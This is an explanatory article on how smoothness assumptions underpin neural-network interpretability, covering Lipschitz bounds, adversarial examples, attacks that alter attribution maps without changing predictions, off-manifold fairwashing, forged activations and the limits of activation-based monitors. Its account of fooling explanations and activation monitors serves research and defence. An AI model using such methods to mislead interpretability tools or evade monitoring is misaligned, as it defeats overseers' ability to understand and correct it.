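# When similar activations do not mean similar processing: smoothness, adversarial examples and certified explanations of neural networks

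## What does an explanation built on activations assume about smoothness?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by correcting the network's errors on example data, and nobody writes down in advance how the finished network should get from an input, such as an image or a sentence, to its output. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find this out afterwards. Many of its methods work on one input at a time: a researcher runs the network, records the intermediate numbers or measures how the output responds to tiny changes, and derives an explanation. People then tend to apply the explanation to other inputs that resemble the first. That step rests on an assumption of smoothness, namely that inputs or internal states close to each other undergo nearly the same processing and so deserve nearly the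 same explanation. (In calculus a smooth function is one with derivatives of every order. Interpretability researchers use the word more loosely.)

### Layers, activations and decisions

A network computes in steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between two activations or move one in a particular direction. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, each layer produces one activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). Attention layers carry information between tokens,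 and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately.

A classifier's last layer gives every class a score, and the class with the highest score is the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, distinguishes the scores from the answer. The scores vary continuously with the input, but the answer jumps wherever two classes swap places at the top. The inputs where this happens form the decision boundary, and the gap between the two highest scores is the margin. Every classifier that gives more than one answer has a decision boundary, so its answer cannot be smooth everywhere, and the important question is how close the boundary is to ordinary inputs.

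### Explaining a network from inside

One family of methods uses gradients. The gradient of a score lists its slope for each input number, meaning how fast the score would rise if that number increased by a tiny amount. Arranged as an image, the slopes form an attribution map, in which large values mark the pixels that matter most to the score at that point. The same calculation works between layers. The overview *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes attribution patching, which estimates how the output would change if one component's activation were replaced with its activation on a different input. The method multiplies the gradient at the first activation by the difference between the two activations. This avoids a separate run of the network for every component, but the estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about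 the same between the two activations.

That condition can fail in practice. The Jacobian lens, Anthropic's tool for reading concepts off a language model's intermediate layers, averages slopes over many token positions into one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*, an informal research note, that the slopes at some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. They got better readings by clustering the activations, fitting a map to each cluster and combining the maps with learned weights, which mostly served to discard the bad clusters. This preliminary result suggests that slopes from some regions of activation space are a poor guide to slopes in the rest.

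A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a layer's activation as input and predicts a property the researcher chose beforehand. *LPASS* (2025), a study of software vulnerability detection, gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example. The probe computes a weighted sum w·a + b of the activation a and compares it with a threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and found in its experiments that classes became steadily easier to separate linearly from one layer to the next. A successful probe is evidence that the activation contains some information in a simple form, but it doesn't show that later layers use that information.

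Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which many researchers put down to superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions along directions that overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixture. In the version that Cirillo and colleagues set out, it turns an activation a into a longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

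h = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc),  â = W_dec·h + b_dec

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of h to zero. Each entry is a candidate feature, which a person or a language model labels by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces this procedure back to automated labelling of neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

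In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) trained transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a long list of features, most of which are zero, but it imitates a computation rather than re-describing a state. Transcoders can be very wide, and those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. SAEs and transcoders are both replacement networks, which are interpretable stand-ins for part of a model. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), another Anthropic paper, builds on transcoders whose features feed into several later layers, and traces the computation on one chosen prompt as a graph of which features influenced which.

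An older and simpler approach explains an input by finding other inputs with similar activations. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) used it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which introduced the image classifier AlexNet. They computed the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for five test images and, for each one, retrieved the six training images with the closest activations. The retrieved dogs and elephants appeared in many different poses, and their images were generally not close to the test image pixel by pixel. The researchers inferred from a small distance between two images' activations that the higher levels of the network "consider them to be similar". This inference relies on almost nothing but the smoothness assumption.

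The newest methods describe activations in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the other model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best competing interpretability tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two language models. The first turns an activation into a description, the second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards a close match. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. The descriptions usually get the theme right but are unreliable on details. For a text about a historical dynasty,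 for instance, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions.

### Measuring sensitivity

To say how smooth any of this is, one needs a number. The usual one is the Lipschitz constant of a function f, the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. When x or f(x) is a list of numbers, the bars stand for a distance. A constant of 3 means that a difference between two inputs can grow at most threefold on its way to the output. For a function of one variable whose graph is a line with bends, L is the steepest slope anywhere on the graph.

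The global constant covers all pairs of inputs, so a single steep spot far from any input of interest can make it large. The local version covers only pairs within a neighbourhood of a given input. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) uses the local version to measure explanations, since there is no reason to expect the same explanation for two very different inputs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives another reason to prefer the local version, which is that the standard upper bound on the global constant multiplies the constants of successive layers and so grows exponentially with depth. Ten layers that can each triple a distance give a bound of 59,049, while the slopes near a particular input may be far smaller.

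The constant also depends on how one measures distance. AlexNet takes in 150,528 numbers, the colour values of a 224-by-224 image. Adding 0.01 to each of them moves the image by 0.01 in maximum distance, which is the largest single change, but by 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, in ordinary Euclidean distance. The same bound therefore means something quite different in each distance, and *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) derives a separate guarantee for each. Neither distance matches human judgement especially well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly alters what a person sees, yet it can be a large move by both measures.

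A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to see how these pieces fit together:

f(x) = ReLU(100x) − ReLU(100x − 1)

The output is 0 for negative x, rises with a slope of 100 until x reaches 0.01, and stays at 1 after that. Suppose the classifier labels an input "yes" when the output exceeds 0.5.

| x | Activation | Output | Answer | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | no | 100 |
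| 0.006 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | yes | 100 |
| 0.009 | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | yes | 100 |
| 0.011 | (1.1, 0.1) | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 0.5 | (50, 49) | 1 | yes | 0 |

The inputs 0.004 and 0.006 are nearly equal, but they fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary at 0.005. The global Lipschitz constant is 100, while the local constant around x = 0.5 is zero. Multiplying the first layer's constant, 100√2, by the second's, √2, gives an upper bound of 200, twice the true global constant. If x were measured in thousandths, the global constant would drop to 0.1 with no change in the network's behaviour, so "nearly equal" is meaningful only relative to the range of inputs the network normally receives.

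### Adversarial examples

The steep stretch is easy to find in the toy network, but in a large network it takes a search, and the first people to search systematically came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017) studied classifiers that compute a continuous score and label a sample malicious when the score is zero or higher. Their attack starts from a malicious sample and follows the gradient to lower the score, staying within a set distance of the start. It easily got malicious PDF files past the detectors they tested. They left the choice of distance to the application, since a spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning.

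Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. They coined the term adversarial example for an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the network gets it wrong. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.063 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong, made the digits barely readable, yet about half of them still got the right label. A deliberate search can therefore easily find small harmful changes that random sampling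 would very rarely find, so testing a network with random noise reveals little about its worst-case behavior.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the smoothness assumption behind many older methods does not hold for deep networks. They also calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight learned layers. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. A bound that high does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a low bound combined with a large margin would prove that none exist within a certain distance.

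In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with those that most strongly activated random directions in activation space. The images for the unit had something recognisable in common, but so did the images for random directions, to the same degree. The researchers note that this kind of inspection covers only a particular subset of inputs and leaves the network's behaviour on other inputs unexplained. A label that fits a feature's strongest examples may well be right, but it doesn't show how a small perturbation affects that feature.

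### Three maps

An explanation built on activations involves three functions. The input-to-activation map is the layers before the activation, and the activation-to-output map is the layers after it. The activation-to-explanation map is the tool that interprets the activation, such as a probe, an SAE or a language model. Each function has its own Lipschitz constant, and any one of them can be steep where the other two are flat.

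If two inputs produce exactly the same activations at a layer (in a transformer, at every token position), everything the network computes from that layer on is also the same. The smoothness assumption is that nearly identical activations lead to nearly identical later computation, but ordinary training does not enforce this.

Retrieving nearest examples depends mainly on a smooth activation-to-output map, because the network has to treat activations that are close at the chosen layer similarly afterwards. The activation-to-explanation map is easier to bound for probes and SAEs than for most tools. The Lipschitz constant of a probe's weighted sum is the length of w, and the SAE encoder above cannot stretch a distance by more than the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Both are computable, although the probe's yes-or-no output still jumps at its threshold. However, applying the reading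 to a neighbouring input also requires a smooth input-to-activation map, and predicting behaviour from the reading requires a smooth activation-to-output map. A transcoder must also respond to small changes as the original layer does, and a close match between their outputs at one activation does not ensure that their slopes match.

When explanations are text descriptions, a whole language model maps activations to explanations, so the map's sensitivity is much harder to bound. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample each description from the model's distribution, so the same activation can yield different texts. They also rescale every activation to the same length before describing it, and Karvonen and colleagues do something similar when they feed activations to their oracle. The reading tool therefore treats two activations that differ only in length the same way, even if the later layers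 of the original network respond to the difference.

Gradients are a special case because the explanation is itself a slope of the network. A Lipschitz bound limits how large the slope can be, but it does not prevent the slope from changing abruptly. Preventing abrupt changes requires low curvature, which means that the gradient changes slowly from point to point. In the toy network, the gradient falls from 100 at x = 0.009 to 0 at x = 0.011, although the answer stays "yes" and the output rises only from 0.9 to 1. Between x = 0.004 and x = 0.006, the gradient stays the same but the answer flips.

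Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, explicitly assume both that a network's prediction stays consistent near an input and that the attribution map does too. They blame misleading explanations mainly on the networks' jagged decision boundaries and less on the explanation methods. If that is right, it is not obvious that explanations should be steady. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola hold that an explanation can be valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant there, but when the network itself is unsteady, they say the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging the network wants an exact trace of what it does, including any quirks, and a steady explanation would not be faithful to an unsteady network. Someone who wants to learn about the underlying phenomenon should insist on what stays constant.

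Inputs can produce the same output without being processed in the same way. The inputs 0.011 and 0.5 in the table both give an output of exactly 1, from activations that lie far apart. The inputs 0.009 and 0.011 get the same answer, but the second unit is off for one and on for the other. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports something comparable in language models. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For prompts that three models answered correctly, the researchers traced each prompt's circuit separately, meaning the set of connected components that caused the behaviour. No single circuit covered the task, and the circuits varied systematically with the structure of the prompt. The experiment shows that one cannot infer the mechanism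 from a correct answer, so a guarantee that the output will stay the same does not guarantee that the explanation of how it came about will still hold. It does not show that a tiny perturbation can change the mechanism, because these prompts differ by more than that.

### Why anyone generalises from single inputs

People explain single inputs largely because that is feasible. The number of possible inputs is astronomical, and no one can yet give a complete account of a large network's mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's team has moved away from the long-term aim of full understanding and towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Part of that work is monitoring models by inspecting their activations directly. Lindsey considers this monitoring more urgent than before because newer models solve more problems without writing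 out their reasoning, so people can detect less by reading the models' text.

An explanation that holds for only one input is nearly useless for a monitor, which has to work on inputs that nobody has examined. If the activation-to-output map is steep, two activations that the monitor rates as equally harmless can lead to different actions. If the tool that reads the activations is steep, the alarm may depend on details that make no difference to the model's behaviour. Ordinary testing on fresh examples might miss both problems, just as testing with random noise can miss a network's weakness to chosen changes. One network still recognised half of the handwritten digits under random noise, even though a far smaller, well-chosen change could make it fail every time.

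## Why can a map of important pixels change when the prediction does not?

A gradient attribution map records slopes, whereas the prediction depends on the height of the function. A small step can end at almost the same height, on ground that slopes a different way. Calculus gives the size of the effect. Let f be the score of the predicted class, x an image and d a small change to it. The gradient ∇f(x) is the map, and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how each slope changes as each input number changes. For small d,

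f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d + ½ d·Hd

∇f(x + d) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hd

When the input changes by a small step d, the gradient map changes by about Hd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score f. The change in the map therefore depends on the curvature, not on how much the score changes. If d is perpendicular to the gradient, the first-order term ∇f(x)·d is zero and the score changes by only about ½ d·Hd, which is quadratic in d. For a step of length 0.001 in a direction where the curvature is 10,000, the map changes by 10 and the score by 0.005.

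A function of two inputs is enough to see this happen:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01·sin(1000·x₂)

Its gradient is (1, 10·cos(1000·x₂)). The second component is +10 at x₂ = 0, zero at about 0.0016 and −10 at about 0.0031. Between the first and last of these points, with x₁ fixed, the output rises by only 0.01 and then returns to its starting value. A map showing the size of each slope would make x₂ ten times as important as x₁ at the first point and irrelevant at the second. Over a wider range, x₂ hardly matters, because moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, while no change in x₂ can shift it by more than 0.02.

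The approximation Hd works only for short steps. At x₂ = 0 the sine curve has no curvature, so Hd predicts no change in the map. The exact change comes from adding up the effect of H along the path between the two points.

ReLU networks are an extreme case. Their output consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so H is zero inside each piece and the slope changes only at the kinks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the map as piecewise constant, which means the map stays the same within each piece and can jump between pieces. In any one network, no slope exceeds the Lipschitz constant L, so two gradients differ by at most 2L. The taxonomy's claim that an attacker can make the jump arbitrarily large therefore can't hold for a single network. In the sine example, L is about 10, and the swing from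 +10 to −10 is close to the limit of 2L.

### Attacks on the explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced adversarial perturbations designed to change the explanation without changing the predicted label. They used 512 labelled photographs from ImageNet that a network called SqueezeNet classified correctly, and also ran tests on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10. They attacked the explanations produced by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels.

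Each attack altered the image in 300 small steps, changing no colour value by more than a fixed limit. From the altered images that the network still gave the original label, it kept the one whose map had changed most. The attacks aimed either to reduce the importance of the top-ranked pixels, to shift the map's centre of mass or to concentrate importance in a chosen region. In a photograph that the network correctly labelled a trailer truck, the researchers moved the importance to a cloud above the truck.

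Even when Ghorbani and colleagues changed images at random, moving every colour value up or down by 8 (the usual range is 0 to 255), the 1,000 most important pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. The deliberate attacks were far more effective. But the figure for random noise exaggerates how much the maps changed. The top 1,000 pixels are only 2% of a 224 by 224 image, and if importance moves from one pixel to its neighbour, this counts as a complete miss even though a viewer would notice nothing. Random noise did not much alter the overall shape of the maps, as they themselves observed, but the attack on the centre of mass did.

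Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, and the sine function suggests why. With a reference point of (0, 0), the method credits x₁ with x₁ and x₂ with 0.01·sin(1000·x₂). The steep slopes cancel along the path, so the credit for x₂ never exceeds 0.01 in size.

Explanations by example were fragile too. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction. For a classifier of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five after a perturbation of size 8. In one case the classifier still labeled the image a sunflower, with slightly higher confidence, but the training images offered as the explanation changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

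Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the number of inputs. Suppose a score depends on a weighted sum w·x, and an attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum rises by ε times the total absolute value of the weights. If w has length 1 and its weights are all equal in size, the increase is 388ε for the 150,528 numbers of a 224-by-224 colour image and 55ε for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. The CIFAR-10 maps were indeed harder to attack.

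They also compared the direction in which changing an image alters the map most with the direction that alters the score most. They plotted the angle between the two for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that fragility of the explanation can be orthogonal to fragility of the prediction. Their analysis of a network with one hidden layer gives a reason. If the hidden units' weight vectors are perpendicular to each other, the score rises fastest along a combination of all of them, but the map changes fastest along the vector of the single unit whose contribution bends most sharply. If 100 units contributed equally to the combination, the angle would be about 84 degrees. An attacker can then distort the map while barely changing the output.

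Methods that never compute a gradient are no more stable. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP divides the output among the input's features by a rule from game theory. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimated the local Lipschitz constants of these and of gradient explanations by searching for the worst nearby input. LIME and similar methods were less stable than gradient methods, even though the search was limited to 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP, compared with 200 for the rest. LIME did worst on handwritten digits, which the researchers attributed to the way it treats an image as a few large patches. The curvature formula doesn't cover this case, and some of the instability may come from LIME's random choice of altered copies. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also give an example for plain gradients,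 in which the network's probability that a photograph showed a bull mastiff went from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but the map changed greatly.

### Bends in a surface of equal output

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map in detail. They looked for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

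where h is the map, g is the full list of class scores and γ sets the balance between the two aims. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and in another case made the map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They tried 100 images for each of six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Every label stayed the same, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001.

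Their explanation is geometric. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. Moving along the surface leaves the score exactly as it was, but wherever the surface bends, the perpendicular turns. In the sine example the surface is a wavy line, x₁ = c − 0.01·sin(1000·x₂). It never strays more than 0.01 from a straight line, and yet its direction changes constantly. Writing n for the gradient scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

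‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max|·dist(p, p₀) ≤ β·C·dist(p, p₀)

Here λ_max measures the sharpest bend in the surface nearby, C depends on the weights, and dist is the length of the shortest route along the surface. This route can be much longer than the straight line. For example, the two points with slopes of +10 and −10 are 0.003 apart in a straight line but about 0.02 apart along the wavy curve.

The parameter β belongs to softplus, a smooth version of ReLU with the formula (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βx)). A small β gives a gentle curve. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound becomes useless. One easy remedy is therefore to keep the original network for predictions but compute the map from a copy that replaces ReLU with softplus, with β set to about 1. On manipulated images, this recovered a map close to the original. An attacker who knows about the copy can attack it directly, though with less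 success.

In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) changed the network itself. The map can move by at most the largest Hessian norm along the path times its length, so they reduced that norm during training in three ways. Weight decay penalises large weights, which enter the bound as a product over the layers. Softplus limits the second derivative of each unit to β/4. The third method penalises the Hessian norm directly. Computing this norm exactly takes one backward pass through the network per input pixel, so they estimated it from random vectors.

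On CIFAR-10, the combination raised the correlation between an image's map and that of a noisy copy from 0.32 to 0.73 for plain gradients, and from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients. The noise was random, so these correlations do not measure how well the trained networks resist deliberate changes, although the theoretical bound covers those too. Pushing any of the measures too far reduced accuracy, most steeply under strong weight decay.

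Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared such remedies under deliberate attack. Their sensitivity score is the largest change in the map's direction that the search finds, less a penalty for changing the output. The results for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ten classes of photographs were:

| Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the map |
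| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 |
| Softplus from the start of training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

The network with the steadiest maps guesses at random. The 2019 remedy swaps the units after training in the copy of the network that produces the map. That copy never has to make predictions, and a larger β would keep it closer to the original, but a steady map may still explain a network that no longer does the task. Vision transformers have less to gain, since they normally use a smooth activation function already. Even a ReLU version, trained in the ordinary way, scored 0.11.

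### A correct map of an irregular function

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the maps they attacked. They argue that each map is correct at its own input, and that the two maps disagree because the network's slopes differ between the two inputs. This defence is hard to fault for the plain gradient. The slope of the sine function at x₂ = 0 is +10, which is the right number for estimating the effect of a change of 0.0001 but not of a change of 0.003.

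The defence has a drawback, because most readers of a map want to apply it to similar inputs too. A doctor who looks at the highlighted part of a scan wants to know which tissue led to the diagnosis, and would expect the same answer from a second scan that looks identical.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual stability tests penalize the explanation method for weaknesses of the network. In one of their examples, adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised the share to 85%. The network does not treat such copies like the original, even though a tester might regard them as equivalent. Kiourti and colleagues would therefore compare maps only between inputs that are close together and receive nearly the same score for the predicted class. They train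 a generative network to produce such inputs and average the change in the map over them.

This removes one source of confusion, but inputs with equal scores can still have different slopes. The sine function has the same output at the points where its slopes are +10 and −10, and the manipulated dog photographs kept almost the same score for every class. Both examples would pass the new test of similarity, but their maps would still differ.

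According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it remains uncertain whether the fine speckle in most gradient maps reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method. The plain gradient is an exact derivative, so its speckle is a property of the function. It is much less clear whether the speckle has any bearing on how the network tells one real photograph from another.

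### Directions that no photograph takes

Most arrangements of pixel values look like static. Within the space of all possible images, realistic ones appear to lie on or near a thin, curved surface called the data manifold. Training examples come from this surface, so training constrains what the network does along it but does little to constrain the slopes in directions that leave it. A gradient includes the slopes in all directions, most of which leave the surface.

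Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. For data on a k-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space, and any classifier with bounded slopes, there is another classifier that gives identical outputs on all the data but has nearly any chosen gradient map. After rescaling, the mean squared error between its map and the chosen one is at most k/D.

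Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The discrimination is visible in the gradient, (0.9, 0.1). The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income, and adds 1000·(0.4·income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender looks negligible.

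Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the manifold. In the loan example, this gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both the honest model and the disguised one, and gender stands out again. For images, this requires first estimating the manifold. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues estimated it with autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and rebuild it. They acknowledge that realistic images may need too many numbers for the approach to work well. On generated digits with 1,024 pixels but only 10 dimensions of variation, the part of the gradient along the manifold had on average 0.31 of the gradient's full length, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction.

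This suggests a reason to dismiss the attacks. Srinivas's *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* discusses models that make the same predictions but have different gradients. A reader commented that gradients and LIME measure behaviour in regions "that we don't actually care about". If so, an unstable map tells us little about how the network handles real inputs.

Projection has two problems. First, a function can also be irregular along the manifold. If x₁ and x₂ both vary freely in the data, the wave in the sine example lies entirely within the manifold and projection removes none of it. Second, the network does respond to changes that leave the manifold. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proves that, for very small random noise, the share of the squared gradient pointing off the manifold equals the share of the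 output's variation that off-manifold noise causes. The off-manifold part of the gradient therefore accurately reflects a real sensitivity. Someone who only gives the network clean photographs can perhaps ignore that sensitivity, but an attacker can use inputs that no camera would produce.

Projected maps look better. In a user study by Bordt and colleagues, participants compared the two parts of an attribution for digit images and judged the part along the manifold more visually meaningful in all 580 comparisons. But this result doesn't establish that the discarded part had no influence on the network's output.

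### Smoothing the map or the network

The most common way to get a cleaner map is to average gradients. SmoothGrad makes several dozen copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and takes the mean of their gradients. Applied to the sine function, with noise of standard deviation 0.003 in x₂, it shrinks the range of the second component from ±10 to about ±0.11. The smoothed gradient is steady and correctly ranks x₁ as the input that matters over larger distances. But it is the gradient of a different function, in which the wave has almost disappeared. For a step of 0.001 from x₂ = 0, the smoothed map predicts a change in output of about 0.0001, whereas the true change is 0.008.

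In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the real function and its smooth stand-in, summed over the data. Because the stand-in usually exists only implicitly, they instead measure how fine-grained the map is, using its average spatial frequency, and how much the explanation method changes that frequency. Lower values of these two measures mean smoother maps and smaller gaps, respectively. They compared a ReLU network with one they trained with softplus units, on the same ten classes of photographs. One of the explanation methods, Grad-CAM, builds a coarse map from the activations and gradients of a late layer.

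| Method | ReLU network: graininess | Gap | Softplus network: graininess | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

The unprocessed gradient of the softplus network is smoother than any of the processed maps of the ReLU network. It also has no gap, because it is the true gradient of the network it describes. Smoothing the ReLU network's explanation made it less faithful to that network. On the full ImageNet collection, Grad-CAM had the largest gap for both networks tested, 0.130 for ResNet-50 and 0.041 for a vision transformer.

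The measured gap is only a proxy for faithfulness because it compares how grainy two maps are. A map that highlights the wrong object could score zero if its texture matched. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, but a large one shows that the method removed detail present in the network's gradient. The comparison also requires a network trained to be smooth. For a ReLU network already in use, the choice is still between a jagged map of the function it computes and a cleaner map of a different function.

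## Do similar activations mean similar processing?

If two inputs produce exactly the same activation at a layer (in a transformer, at every token position), the later layers process them identically, because those layers receive no other input.

Similar activations at one layer do not imply that earlier layers processed the inputs similarly. In the toy network from the first section, every negative input gives the activation (0, 0), so the second layer receives the same values for −1 and −1000. But the first layer's first unit computed −100 for −1 and −100,000 for −1000 before ReLU replaced both with zero.

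If the activations are only nearly identical, the local Lipschitz constant of the map from activations to outputs limits how far apart the outputs can be. With a constant of 10,000, activations 0.01 apart may give outputs up to 100 apart, so we can't infer similar outputs from similar activations without also knowing how steep the later layers are.

When the inputs are different texts, the relevant case is almost always activations that are nearly equal, not exactly equal. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. In a transformer with smooth activation functions, the squared distance between two fixed prompts' activations is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights do separate the prompts, which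 rules out the first case, so randomly chosen starting weights fall outside that set with probability 1. The paper also shows that gradient descent does not lead into the set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same activations. Different prompts can still give identical activations in some cases, for instance when engineers round a model's numbers to a few permitted values. The theorem also sets no minimum distance, so two very different prompts could still have extremely close activations.

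### One picture with the activation of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that an image can look like one photograph and have almost the activation of another. They took a source photograph and an unrelated guide photograph, and searched for the image I that minimises

‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖²

where φ is the input-to-activation map up to a chosen layer. No colour value could differ from the source by more than 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, which left the change practically invisible.

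They tried 100 random pairs of source and guide images on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and targeted its last hidden layer. The network assigned the altered image the guide's label in 95 cases and a third label in the other 5, so being close to the guide in that layer was not always enough to get the guide's label.

They also ran the test on AlexNet, at the layer its inventors had used to retrieve similar photographs. Excluding the guide itself, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 72% of pairs, and shared at least two of the three in 97%. If the source showed a dog and the guide a teapot, an explanation by nearest example would present the altered dog image alongside the images closest to the teapot.

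Sabour and colleagues compared such forged activations in CaffeNet with those of ordinary photographs near the guide, and found the forgeries typical of that neighbourhood. A monitor for unusual activations at that layer would have struggled to detect them. The forgeries are specific to one network, however. On average, 54% of the altered images also fooled other networks, but usually not into giving the guide's label.

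The steep part here is the input-to-activation map. The later layers mostly did what one would predict from the activation, so a reader who concluded that the network was handling the picture as a teapot would have been right about those layers, even though the picture did not show a teapot.

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, reproduced the weakness of the 2012 networks in CLIP and ImageBind, two models that place images and text in a shared space. They report the same result for every image they used, and had to multiply the alterations by 50 to make them visible in print. They also explain why the opposite failure should occur, where the image changes but the activation hardly does. A small change d to an image moves its activation by about J·d, where J is the matrix of slopes. The image has more numbers than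 the activation, so J·d must be zero in some directions. The activation hardly responds to changes in those directions, but it can move very fast in others.

### Different pictures with the same activation

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for large changes to an image that do not affect a network's output. They built a classifier that can run backwards. Its final activation has as many entries as the image. The class scores take up 1,000 of these entries, and the rest do not affect the classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining entries from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.

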